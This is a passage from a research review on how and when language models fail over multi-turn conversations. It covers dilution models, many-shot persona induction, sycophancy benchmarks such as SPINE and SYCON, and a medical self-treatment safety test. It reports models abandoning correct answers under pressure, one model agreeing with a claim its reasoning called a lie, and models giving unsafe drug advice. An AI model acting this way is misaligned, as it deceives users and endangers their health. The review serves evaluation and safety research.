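Predicting when a model will fail from a curve of fading influence requires an assumption about how lost influence leads to failure. If failure happens whenever influence drops below a fixed level, otherwise identical conversations should all fail at the same number of tokens, with the hazard at zero until then. If the risk instead rises in proportion to the attention lost, the hazard climbs quickly and then flattens out. With a 500-token instruction and 500 tokens per turn, half of the total rise comes in the first turn and 90% within nine turns. In both cases, timing depends on the number of tokens, so making every message half as long should roughly double the number of turns before failure.

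Dongre and colleagues use an equation to explain the stable level of drift that they observed. D_t is the distance from their reference model, GPT-4.1, at turn t, and they fit its change from one turn to the next:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t + noise

If b is negative, a large distance tends to shrink and a small one tends to grow, and the process settles around −a/b. With a = 6 and b = −0.3, for example, the settling point is 20, and each turn closes 30% of the remaining gap. The estimated settling point for Llama-3.1-8B was 20.4 without reminders of the user's goal and 17.6 with reminders at turns 4 and 7.

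A negative b is weaker evidence for a restoring force than it looks. If random error makes D_t too high at one turn, the next measured change will tend to be negative even when nothing is pulling the model back. The runs were also only about ten turns long, and the goals were things like booking a flight or keeping to a word limit.

If drift settles, the distance fluctuates around a stable level, and occasional large fluctuations would cause failures at a roughly constant rate. After the first few turns, the failure times would look the same as under repeated chance. Reminders would distinguish the two, because they would reduce failures if drift had settled but have no effect under repeated chance. In the fitted equation with b = −0.3, a reminder that lowers the distance at one turn has lost 83% of its effect five turns later, so reminders would have to continue throughout the conversation.

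### Earlier exchanges as evidence

In the evidence account, the timing of a failure depends on how many precedents the conversation contains. Bigelow and colleagues treat a model's next answer as a choice between two hypotheses about the character it is playing, such as that it is a narcissist or that it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the formula can then be built in four steps.

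1. Before any examples, the log odds of the persona are b. For a character that training has suppressed, b is well below zero.
2. Every earlier answer that fits the persona counts equally against the alternative, so N such answers would add an amount proportional to N.
3. Earlier studies found that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the number of examples, so later examples add less than early ones. Multiplying N by N^(−α) allows for this, and the total becomes γN^(1−α), where γ sets the strength of the evidence.
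4. Steering the activations along the persona's direction with strength m adds a·m, whatever the context contains.

Together these give

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the log odds. It passes 50% when the log odds reach zero, so the number of examples at the crossover is

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

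Suppose there is no steering (m = 0) and α is 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. With γ = 1, the crossover comes at N = 16 if b = −4 and at N = 9 if b = −3. A fairly small difference between two models' starting points can therefore almost halve the number of precedents needed.

| Matching examples (N) | b = −4, γ = 1 | b = −3, γ = 1 | b = −12, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | under 0.001% |
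| 4 | 12% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 5% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 25 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 36 | 88% | 95% | 99.8% |

The last column has the same crossover as the b = −4, γ = 1 column but a much sharper change, because both the initial resistance and the evidence are three times as strong. The evidence account therefore allows either a gradual or an abrupt shift. To predict which, researchers need to estimate b and γ separately, but the crossover fixes only their ratio for a given α.

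Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three sets represent psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two represent moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They varied the number of examples and the steering strength, and averaged each result over 100 random sets of examples.

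For data left out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and predicted and actual crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, although the crossover correlation was lower for Qwen, at 0.91. The larger Llama-3.1-70B took up the personas after only a few examples, so greater capability may make the crossover happen earlier.

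These correlations are limited evidence about timing. When fitting the formula, the team left out some steering strengths but no numbers of examples, so the data always covered the full range of 0 to 128 examples. The test therefore doesn't show whether the first ten exchanges of a conversation predict what happens at the fortieth. The formula also describes averages over many sets of examples, which can hide jumps in individual cases.

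*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) gives some support from inside a model. It used the same persona data and expressed Llama-3.1-8B's activations as a mixture of three personas. As the number of statements from one persona rose from 0 to 128, that persona's share of the mixture rose from a third to 0.95. The paper calls this evidence qualitative because there was no correct value to compare with at each step. The three shares also had to add up to one, so they can't show how far the model had moved from its ordinary assistant character.

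### Precedents in an ordinary conversation

The biggest difference between the formula and a real conversation is what N counts. In the experiments, N counts uniform yes/no examples that all point the same way, and the experimenters wrote the answers. In an ordinary conversation, most of the assistant's replies are proper, some are slightly improper, and many have nothing to do with the rule.

The derivation suggests how to treat a mixture of proper and improper replies. Before Bigelow and colleagues simplify it, the evidence term is γN^(−α) multiplied by the number of matching answers minus the number of non-matching ones. They never tested this form on mixed examples. In the pharmacy assistant's conversation, two of the nineteen replies before turn 20 were improper, at turns 8 and 14. With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the predicted chance of failure is about 0.06% at turn 20, compared with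 1.8% at turn 1. The seventeen proper replies outweigh the two improper ones, so the formula predicts that the assistant becomes safer over a long conversation.

However, a chat about soup may not be evidence either way. If only the three replies about medical matters count (one refusal and two lapses), the predicted chance at turn 20 is 3.2%. The two predictions differ by a factor of about fifty solely because of which replies count as evidence.

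If only outright failures count as precedents, the evidence account gives no reason for the hazard to rise before the first failure, because there are no precedents yet. It does predict that a second failure will follow more easily, which is consistent with the persistence that Simhi and colleagues found. The account can explain a rising hazard before any failure only if milder lapses count as partial evidence. An experimenter could test that by rewriting the mild lapses and leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged.

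Models also don't update at the rate given by Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) gave seven open models evidence one piece at a time and compared their estimates with the mathematically correct ones. In the simplest task, the model was shown 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next flip. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. The smaller models could also give visibly different estimates when the same flips arrived in one message instead of over many turns. A crossover measured with examples given in a single prompt may therefore come at a different number of turns in a conversation.

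In another task, the models judged who was at fault in a social conflict described by a user. They favored the user more when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same account. Sycophancy can therefore affect how much weight models give each piece of evidence, which makes it hard to treat sycophancy and evidence accumulation as separate processes that each determine when failures occur.

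### How steady change could end in a sudden switch

Another theory attributes the eventual failure to the model's own good output. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, describe a competition between acceptable output, B, and harmful output, D. They represent each as a vector (a list of numbers) and compare how well B and D match the context so far. They measure the match with a dot product, which grows with both the similarity and the length of the vectors, so B can match a longer D better than it matches itself.

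In that case, every B that the model writes joins the context and tilts the contest slightly towards D. If the opening prompt gives B a lead, the switch comes after

n* = B's initial lead / the tilt from each B

rounded up to a whole number. The full formula weights each part of the context by how much attention it attracts. With a lead of 0.35 and a tilt of 0.1, the model would write B four times and then switch to D. It is the same arithmetic as the gap and push described earlier, except that no user has to do the pushing. If B matches itself better than it matches D, the tilt goes the other way and acceptable output keeps itself going.

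Under that first condition, the theory predicts that proper replies make failure more likely, whereas the mixed-evidence calculation predicts that they make it less likely. Adding proper replies to a transcript without changing the rest of the text would show which effect is stronger for a given model and topic.

The tests so far provide little evidence about delayed failures. Johnson and Huo compared predictions with outcomes for 18 combinations of model and prompt. The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 15 of the 16 cases that were not too close to call. However, most switches were immediate, so always predicting an immediate switch would have been right in 13 of the 18 cases. The models had between 124 million and 410 million parameters and included GPT-2, which dates from before developers routinely gave chat models safety training. Also, n*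 is measured in pieces of output, not conversation turns. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the theory to networks with many interacting layers, again with tests on GPT-2.

### Predictions for the five causes

No comparable formula predicts the turn at which persona drift leads to failure. One finding is that the latest message largely determines how Assistant-like the next reply is, which suggests that risk should follow the topic. It could rise at any turn and should fall again when the user changes the subject. Risk should climb steadily with conversation length only if conversations tend to become more personal or more unusual as they go on.

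For sycophancy, the predicted timing depends on whether pressure adds up. If each objection acts separately and with the same force, a model that resists the first will usually resist the rest, so most failures will come straight after the first objection. If objections add up, failures will be spread over later turns, and the most firmly held answers will last longest. In both cases, the timing of failures should depend on when the objections start, so ten turns of small talk beforehand should make little difference.

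Changing the size of the turns would help distinguish some of these explanations. Suppose that conversations in one set have twenty turns of 200 tokens and those in another have five turns of 800, so that each conversation totals 4,000 tokens, and that all begin with the same instruction. Dilution predicts that the instruction would lose about the same amount of influence by the end in both sets. If failure were instead a matter of repeated chance, with a 2% risk at each turn, 33% of the twenty-turn conversations would fail, compared with 10% of the five-turn ones. For sycophancy, the result would depend on the number of objections, so the experimenter would have to keep that number equal across the two sets.

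In the table below, "derived" means the entry follows from a formula if the formula's assumptions hold, and "informal" means it rests on a plausible interpretation of the cause.

| Cause | What drives the clock | Expected shape | What should remove the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context dilution | Tokens added after the instruction (derived) | Influence falls steeply early and slowly later (derived); hazard rises early, then flattens (informal) | Cutting the text in between (derived); restating the rule near the end (informal) |
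| Evidence accumulation | Earlier exchanges that match the unwanted behaviour (derived) | S-shaped rise in N^(1−α), with a crossover at N*, when all examples match (derived); rising hazard before a first failure if mild lapses count (informal) | Replacing the matching replies with proper ones (derived) |
| Persona drift | Topic and latest message (informal) | Risk rises and falls with the topic, at any turn (informal) | Changing the topic, or steering activations back towards the Assistant (informal) |
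| Sycophancy | Pressure from the user (informal) | Failures soon after pressure starts, or later if objections add up (informal) | Replacing objections with neutral messages of the same length (informal) |
| Repeated chance | Number of attempts (derived) | Flat hazard; survival falls by the same proportion each turn (derived) | Lowering the risk per reply; editing the history has no effect (derived) |

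## Timed tests of yielding to pressure

If a model gives in because of what the user wants, its failures should follow the user's objections, no matter how long the conversation has lasted. Several research teams have tested this by having a user object to a model's answer, often repeatedly, and recording whether and when the model changes it. Most of the questions are harmless, but the researchers know exactly when the pressure began and what the user said.

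### Eight challenges to a correct answer

*Time-To-Inconsistency* uses MT-Consistency, a benchmark from *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) with 700 questions in 39 subjects. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, answered each question and then faced up to eight challenges. The mildest challenge is "Are you sure?" In others, the user claims to be an expert, says that most people disagree, calls the reply stupid, or names a wrong answer and asks the model to agree. The study kept only conversations that began with a correct answer and counted the first incorrect answer after that as the failure.

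The study turned each user message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between consecutive messages. The distance is 0 for messages with the same meaning and about 1 for unrelated ones. Larger distances were associated with a higher hazard, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. If that ratio is for one full unit of distance, the hazard at a distance of 0.3 is about 1.6 times the hazard at 0.

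*Time-To-Inconsistency* calls these jumps semantic drift, but the topic of the conversation hardly moved. Six of the eight challenges are worded identically in every conversation, and the other two differ only in the wrong answer they name. A big jump between challenges therefore mostly means that the user switched to a very different kind of challenge, for example from a polite question to an insult.

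The paper lists the challenges but doesn't give the order in which they were used, which matters a lot for interpreting the results. If the order never changed, each round had its own challenge and a nearly fixed jump, so the effect of the jump can't be separated from the effect of the challenge. If the order varied, comparisons within a round would be more informative, though a bigger jump might still only be a sign of a more forceful message.

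The order of the challenges also affects what the timing shows. Of the 140 conversations that the study used to test a warning system, 88 failed, at round 5.7 on average. If the risk had been constant, the same number of failures would have come at about round 3.9 on average, so the risk must have risen over the eight rounds. The rise could come from objections whose effects add up or from a script that puts its most effective challenges last, but not from mixing easy and hard questions.

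### Does accumulated change protect a model?

The study also adds up the jumps and reports that a larger total goes with a lower hazard of failure. It suggests that models adapt to a conversation that shifts gradually, and argues that the effect is real because it appears in two statistical models. One, a Cox model, compares conversations at the same round using the total so far. The other, an accelerated-failure-time model, predicts how long each conversation will last from summaries of that conversation. In this second model, accumulated change multiplied the expected time to failure by 1.4 to 2.6.

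If the summaries cover every round that took place, the second model is vulnerable to immortal-time bias, because only long conversations can build up large totals.

The accuracy of these models in the last round is also suspicious. One version's forecast error, the average squared gap between the predicted chance of survival and the outcome, was 0.27 at round 4 and 0.000 at round 8. Predicting a 37% chance of survival for all 140 test conversations would give an error of about 0.23. The summaries may have revealed how long each conversation lasted, or the scoring may have mishandled the conversations that never failed.

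The Cox model avoids immortal-time bias by counting accumulated change only up to the current round, but the earlier loss of weak answers could still create a false protective effect. Suppose half of the answers are firm, with a 2% risk of yielding at any challenge. The other half are weak, with a 30% risk after a big jump and 10% after a small one. Weak answers make up 27% of the survivors after three big jumps and 44% after three small jumps. If the next jump is small for everyone, the hazard is 4.1% in the big-jump group and 5.5% in the small-jump group. The group with more accumulated change looks safer because the big jumps have already removed more of its weak answers.

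Elsewhere, the paper reports the opposite result. It labels the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as high-risk, and their median survival is 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. The same figures appear in a table that groups conversations by predicted risk, so the label may be a mistake. Even without this contradiction, the claim that accumulated change protects models is weak.

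Bogdanov and colleagues used a less biased method for their marshmallow test. Their data have one row for each agent at each step, ending when the agent gives in, and the baseline risk can differ from step to step. The analysis therefore compares an agent only with others still waiting at the same step. The same method would remove the bias from conversation length in MT-Consistency, but dealing with sorting would still require running each question repeatedly.

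### Turn of Flip and the objections to it

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduces SYCON Bench, which has 500 prompts of five turns each and two metrics. Turn of Flip is the turn at which the model first abandons its position, and Number of Flips is how many times it changes sides. If a model's five replies to a claim are "for, for, against, for, against", its Turn of Flip and Number of Flips are both 3. A model that switches at turn 3 and stays there has the same Turn of Flip but only one flip.

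In the benchmark's debate setting, the model defends an assigned position while the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement, so a rising hazard can't be due to harder challenges. It could be in the other two settings, on stereotypes and false assumptions, because they use fixed sequences of different challenges.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that a flip count does not measure whether the model had a good reason to change its position. The scripted users never offer a good reason, so every change counts as a failure. The count also misses cases where the model flatters the user or gradually softens its advice without changing sides.

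To show the problem, they wrote 55 scenarios in which the user presents valid new evidence partway through, and ran them with GPT-5.6-Luna. SYCON's judge recorded a flip in 25. Their own judge passed 14 of those as proper revisions and failed the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the flip. It also failed nine conversations in which SYCON's judge recorded no flip.

This test does not show that SYCON's scores on its own prompts are wrong, since the users in those prompts offer no evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that they applied SYCON's judge to scenarios it was not built for. The objection matters more for anyone using Turn of Flip on real conversations, where the user may well be right.

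### When failures appear in FIGS

*FIGS* replaces the fixed script with a simulated user that follows a plan but reacts to the model's replies. Each conversation has five turns (ten by the paper's count, which treats each message as a turn). It tested eight models on up to 390 sycophancy scenarios each. With an ordinary system prompt, the models failed in 26% to 64% of scenarios.

For each failure, the judge quoted the sentence that showed it most clearly. Only 6% of these sentences were in the first reply, compared with 17% in the second, 20% in the third, 26% in the fourth and 31% in the fifth. The paper concludes that sycophancy builds over turns, but notes that the clearest failure need not be the first, so failures may have started earlier than these figures suggest, but not later. The plans also schedule the user's pressure over the five turns, which builds in some delay because a model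 can't give way to pressure before it starts.

A second set of runs provides evidence about context dilution. These runs used a system prompt that told the models to put accuracy first, and failures fell to between 1% and 22%. If that instruction had lost influence as the conversation grew, it should have prevented a smaller share of failures in later replies. Multiplying the reported shares by the number of quoted failures gives a drop of roughly 80% in both the first reply (from about 85 to 16) and the fifth (from about 440 to 90). The instruction was still working after five turns, but these runs don't show whether it would have worked after fifty.

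### Up to 25 turns of argument

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models in arguments of up to 25 turns. A language model played a sincere but mistaken user, who read each reply, picked one of 24 tactics and wrote a new one-sentence argument. The tested models received 100 questions that assume something false and 100 that assume a stereotype. A judge scored every reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (asserts the false claim as a general truth). A score of 0 counted as a collapse and ended the conversation.

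The four commercial models gave in to the false assumptions in 25% to 51% of conversations within five turns and in 65% to 97% within 25. They endorsed the stereotypes in 0% to 41% of conversations within five turns and in 20% to 62% within 25. Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, which is true of the total number of failures. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed no stereotypes within five turns and 20 within 25 turns.

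But a running total can only grow, so it doesn't show whether the twentieth challenge is more effective than the second. The table below gives the average hazard, or risk per challenge, for the false assumptions, excluding questions the model already got wrong at turn 1.

| Model | Turns 2–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15% | 32% | 11% | 6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 14% | 9% | 8% | 4% |
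| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 6% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 9% | 7% | 8% | 8% | 5% |

For the commercial models, the risk per challenge was lower after turn 10 than before it. The later figures rest on few conversations (Gemini had only seven left after turn 10), but the general pattern is clear enough. The totals grew mostly because the models faced more challenges.

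Gemini's rise from 15% to 32% is an exception. Of the 49 conversations still going after turn 5, 42 collapsed by turn 10, compared with about 27 expected at the earlier rate. GPT-5.6 Terra's risk on the stereotypes also rose, with no collapses in the first four challenges and ten in the next five. If each collapse had been equally likely at any of the nine challenges, the chance of none in the first four would be about 0.3%. A cumulative effect of the objections would explain both rises, but so would a simulated user that found better arguments as it learned how the model replied.

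The later decline has at least three possible explanations. The model may have abandoned its weaker answers first, leaving the firmer ones. The simulated user had to find a new argument every time and may have used up its best ones. Or each firm reply may have made the next one more likely to be firm, as the evidence-accumulation formula predicts. Rerunning the same questions many times would test the first explanation, and editing the model's earlier replies would test the third.

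Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, shows no such clear decline. Its input limit forced the researchers to show it only the ten most recent turns, so the number of turns in its context stopped growing after turn 10. Its risk of yielding stayed between 5% and 9%. This would fit repeated chance, or a constant pressure that acts anew at each challenge. A fairly flat curve may also hide a rising risk in individual conversations, because the conversations most prone to yielding tend to drop out early, which lowers the pooled risk among those that remain.

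### What moved the collapse earlier

*SPINE* shows most clearly that pressure matters when it changes the user but keeps the same questions. Within five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed in 20% of conversations against the fixed scripts from SYCON Bench, 50% against the adaptive user, and 33% against an adaptive user limited to four tactics. All three tests had the same number of turns, so the turn number alone cannot explain when the model gives way.

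Random sampling of the model's replies had little effect on how often DeepSeek collapsed. Tang and colleagues ran it at four levels of randomness, including none, and at each level it collapsed within 25 turns in 91% to 93% of conversations. Chance could still affect the outcome through the simulated user's messages, which varied from run to run.

The model weakened most often after emotional arguments. The judge's score fell after 44% of them, compared with 22% of plain disagreements. But the simulated user chose its tactics after reading the model's replies, so it may have used emotional arguments when the model was already weakening. Assigning the tactics at random would show whether emotional arguments caused the difference.

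Some models write out their reasoning before they reply. Where this reasoning was available, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of collapses, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation, DeepSeek spent eleven turns explaining that traffic lights detect metal and do not weigh cars. At turn 12 it agreed with the user, although it described agreeing as a lie in its written reasoning. Such reasoning is better evidence of sycophancy than the timing, because a model that had lost track of the right answer would be unlikely to write it down. However, written reasoning may not reflect everything that produces a reply.

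Tang and colleagues found that a fall in the score did not reliably predict a later collapse. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 26 conversations on false assumptions without collapsing, but in 21 of them it gave at least one reply that dropped the correct fact and weakened its position. This counts against the idea that mild lapses build up as precedents until the model fails, at least under this kind of pressure.

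The strict definition of collapse leaves out some harmful replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 38 conversations about the stereotypes without collapsing, but in 16 of them it recommended acting on the stereotype. It told one user to behave as if everyone in a country were out to get them, while saying the user didn't have to believe it. If a safety team counted such advice as a failure, many failure turns would come earlier.

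Grading errors can also change the turn at which a failure is recorded. The judge agreed with a human on 88 of 100 replies, half of them collapses. False alarms accumulate because a conversation ends at the first reply that the judge marks as a collapse. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of sound replies would end 22% of 25-turn conversations early, even if the model never collapsed. The size of this problem varies with the grader. When Pulipaka and colleagues had two models grade the same answers in a different sycophancy test, one flagged 93 conversations and the other flagged 40.

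### Yielding or just answering again

When a user objects, a model may change its answer only because it has to answer again. Huang and Zhang (2026) control for this in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* with a method called SycoLens. They replay a question and the model's answer, add one line from the user, and ask for the answer again in a set form. In the matched control, they delete the user's line and keep everything else the same. The effect of the pressure is the difference in how often the model changes its answer with and without that line.

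The control makes a large difference for some models. On the deeper arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any pressure. If a model had a 26% chance of changing its answer each time someone asked again, 78% of its conversations would contain a change within five rounds. A timed test without a control would count all of those conversations as yielding to pressure, many of them in the first round or two.

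Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven models. Some of the user's lines state the opposite answer, and others dispute the model's answer without offering another. On 240 short moral scenarios, the models' rankings for giving way to the two kinds of line were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. For GPT-5 mini, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised the share of changed answers by 38 percentage points, and a mild dispute raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points.

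The order of challenges in MT-Consistency also matters because its eight messages include both kinds. If a script opens with disputes, a model like Haiku will tend to fail early and a model like GPT-5 mini late. Reversing the script could reverse that pattern without any change in either model.

Early failures also depend on how sure the model was at the start. Huang and Zhang asked each moral question 21 times before applying any pressure. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where the answers were mixed than where all 21 agreed. In a long test, the uncertain answers would therefore tend to drop out first, and this kind of sorting makes a hazard fall. But for the three models that moved most, questions with 21 identical answers still accounted for about half of the total effect.

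A model that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake. When challenged on arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than correct ones. It visibly recalculated 15% of the time in the control and between 70% and 91% of the time under four of the six polite challenges. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. *Time-To-Inconsistency* starts only from correct answers, so it doesn't count such corrections as failures, but it can still include answers that an unsure model happened to get right.

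SycoLens uses only one challenge, so it provides no direct evidence about a tenth challenge. But applying the same control before each reply in a *SPINE* conversation would show whether the effect of the user's latest argument grows.

### Different kinds of pressure

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) compare the same pressure at two points in a conversation. They tested five models on 462 questions about images, including clocks, pathology slides and mathematical figures. The user suggests a wrong answer either with the question (the "single-turn" setting) or after the model has answered (the "multi-turn" setting). Each conversation contains only one such suggestion, though the paper describes the multi-turn setting as repeated pressure. The settings therefore differ in whether the model has already committed to an answer.

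When they came with the question, claims of authority led models to the suggested answer in 45% of cases on average, and claims that others agree did so in 40%. When the claims came after the model had answered, the order reversed, with averages of 35% for authority and 41% for agreement. Models varied a lot, though, and the order changed only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.2. Grok's two rates were almost equal when the claims came with the question.

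Committing to an answer also affected the models differently. Averaged over all five kinds of pressure, Grok's rate of adopting the wrong answer fell from 37% to 11% once it had answered, while Claude's rose from 40% to 51%. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate hardly changed. A difference in failure rates between turn 1 and turn 2 may therefore reflect how a model treats its own earlier answer, and the direction of this effect varies by model.

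Some evidence from inside a model suggests that yielding takes several forms. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, 948 situations involving social pressure. They used system prompts to make it agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. A classifier using only the replies identified the form 58% of the time. One using the model's activations identified it every time from layer 14 onward, and a similar classifier was 97% accurate when the pressure came from the situation alone.

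Flattery from the user mainly moved the activations along directions tied to approval-seeking, while pressure from a group moved them along directions tied to warmth and conflict avoidance. If these mechanisms are separate, an insult followed by an appeal to authority may not add up the way two insults would, and counting all objections together would be a poor way to predict when the model yields.

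That conclusion would go beyond the evidence. According to the abstract, the three forms rely on distinct attention circuitry, but the detailed results show that they mostly share the same attention heads. Removing the directions specific to each form changed the model's output by less than 7%, so the model doesn't depend on them. Jain and colleagues also say that the activations may reflect only differences in the wording of the situations. The study covers one model and doesn't measure when the model yields to pressure.

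### When an early flip is evidence of sycophancy

Two hypothetical models each answer a question correctly and change their answer at the first objection. The first model gives the same answer 99 times out of 100 when asked repeatedly. It changes that answer in 2% of replays without the objection and in 40% with it. The second model is right only 70 times out of 100, and it changes its answer in 28% of replays without the objection and in 35% with it. Both models fail at the same turn, but the objection raises the first model's rate of changing its answer by 38 percentage points and the second's by only 7, so the second model's early change mostly reflects uncertainty.

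In Yao and colleagues' terms, a flip shows only that the push was at least as large as the gap, and the gap may have been small. An early flip is therefore good evidence of sycophancy when the answer was firm, the model rarely changes its answer in the control condition, and the user gave no new reason. The evidence is stronger if the model switches to the answer the user wanted, or if its written reasoning still supports the old one. Without those checks, a flip may also mean that the model was guessing or that it properly reconsidered the question.

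An early flip rules out any explanation of that failure that needs a long conversation. Sycophancy can still cause a late flip, as the rising risk in *SPINE* shows, because some models may resist the first few objections and yield to later ones. But in *SPINE* and MT-Consistency the objections start straight after the first answer, so the number of objections and the length of the conversation grow together. Putting neutral conversation before the first objection would separate the two effects. If the model then gave way after fewer objections, the added length would have made it less resistant to pressure.

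## Timed tests of unsafe replies

In most timed tests, harmful replies tend to come early, as do changed answers to factual questions. One of these tests, *TAF-MED*, has 500 scenarios in which users with a serious illness, such as a dental infection that has spread to the neck, say they intend to treat themselves. Each scenario has three user messages written in advance. Eight models answered every message in July 2026, with randomness turned off where the provider allowed it.

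A language model graded every reply using the conversation up to that point. A reply was unsafe if it helped the user carry out the plan, for instance by confirming a drug or giving a dose, even if it also urged the user to see a doctor. A middle grade, "leaky", covered replies that disclosed relevant information about medicines but didn't help the user carry out the plan. Two physicians graded a sample of 400 conversations, and the model's grades matched theirs for 94% of the replies. The model missed unsafe replies more often than it wrongly flagged other replies as unsafe, so the true failure rates are probably somewhat higher than the measured ones.

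### Failure at the first follow-up

Of the 4,000 conversations, 2,915 began with a safe reply. In 1,789 of those (61.4%) the model later gave an unsafe one, and in 1,565 (53.7%) it did so at turn 2. Only 224 first failed at turn 3.

The table below shows the hazards calculated from the published counts. The columns for turns 2 and 3 include only conversations that began safe, and the last column shows how often a safe third reply followed an unsafe second one.

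| Model | Unsafe at turn 1 | Hazard at turn 2 | Hazard at turn 3 | Safe again at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 22% | 4% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 35% | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 44% | 8% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 58% | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 63% | 21% | 16% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 25% | 66% | 47% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55% | 67% | 38% | 4% |
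| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 89% | 66% | 9% |
| All | 26% | 54% | 17% | 20% |

The hazard fell between turns 2 and 3 in all eight models, although it should keep rising if safeguards wear away steadily. Sorting could cause some of that fall. But the test continued after a failure, so all 4,000 conversations have a graded third reply, and sorting can't affect the share of unsafe replies among all of them. That share also fell, from 63.0% to 53.1%. Seven models gave fewer unsafe replies at turn 3 than at turn 2, and Llama 4 Maverick gave the same number.

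The rise from turn 1 to turn 2 is harder to interpret because the user first asks directly for medication, then pursues the same aim with different questions. The first exchange may have weakened the model's caution, or the model might have answered the second question whenever it was asked. *TAF-MED* suggests that later replies may give too little weight to the intention the user stated at the start, but says the test can't identify the mechanism.

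Putting the declared intention and the second question in one opening message would test whether the first exchange matters. If the model gave unsafe replies just as often, the first exchange would not have mattered. Sending the second question alone would not work as a control, because the same answer may be safe to give someone who hasn't announced a plan to act on it.

### The same kinds of question at turns 2 and 3

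All seven kinds of follow-up appear at both turn 2 and turn 3, so this comparison is fairer. Among conversations that began safe, the reply at turn 2 was unsafe 21.5% of the time for questions about what to get from a pharmacy, 79.9% for questions that compared the user with another patient, and 75.5% for general educational questions.

The unsafe rates for the four riskiest kinds of question were 15 to 27 percentage points lower at turn 3 than at turn 2. The rate hardly changed for pharmacy questions, and it rose 2 points for questions about alternative treatments and 6 points for questions about doses. A change in the mix of questions does not explain the overall fall, because turn 3's unsafe rate would still have been about 43% with turn 2's mix. This comparison is imperfect because the test did not assign the kinds of question to scenarios at random.

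Context dilution could act within a single turn. If a user's opening message has 50 words and the model replies with 200, the message's share of attention drops to 20% by the end of the reply, assuming attention is spread evenly over the words. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the longest replies (a median of 577 words) and failed most often, while Grok 4.3 wrote the shortest (149 words) and failed least. But the six models in between show no clear relation between reply length and failure rate, and longer replies could fail more often simply because they have more room for the name of a drug. Dilution also predicts that replies in turn 3 will be at least as unsafe as those in turn 2.

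### Recovery and partial lapses

After 495 of the 2,521 unsafe second replies, the model gave a safe third one. Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this about half the time. Slow erosion has trouble explaining these recoveries, because if accumulated text had weakened a safeguard, adding more text should not restore it.

Some of these recoveries came too late to protect the user. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 first refused to name an antibiotic, then listed several at turn 2 and warned that pills would not be enough. At turn 3 it pointed out that it had already given the names and urged the user to go to an emergency room. The grader marked that reply safe. That reply shows that the model could still refuse, but the user already had the names.

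Failures also tended to persist. After an unsafe second reply, the reply at turn 3 was unsafe 74% of the time, compared with 12% after a safe one. The rate after a leaky reply was in between. Among conversations that began safe, 36% of those with a leaky second reply failed at turn 3, compared with 12% of those with a safe one, and the leaky group failed more often in all eight models.

The evidence account predicts this result if mild lapses count as precedents. The same result would occur if some scenarios were simply more likely than others to elicit unsafe behavior, because such a scenario would produce both the leaky reply and the unsafe one. Replacing the leaky reply with a firm refusal and rerunning turn 3 would distinguish between these explanations. *TAF-MED* proposes a similar control for the first turn, in which every model would start from the same safe reply.

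The exact rates depend on the settings. An earlier run with less uniform settings put GPT-5.4's rate of later failure 18 points higher.

### Longer tests and the user's part in the timing

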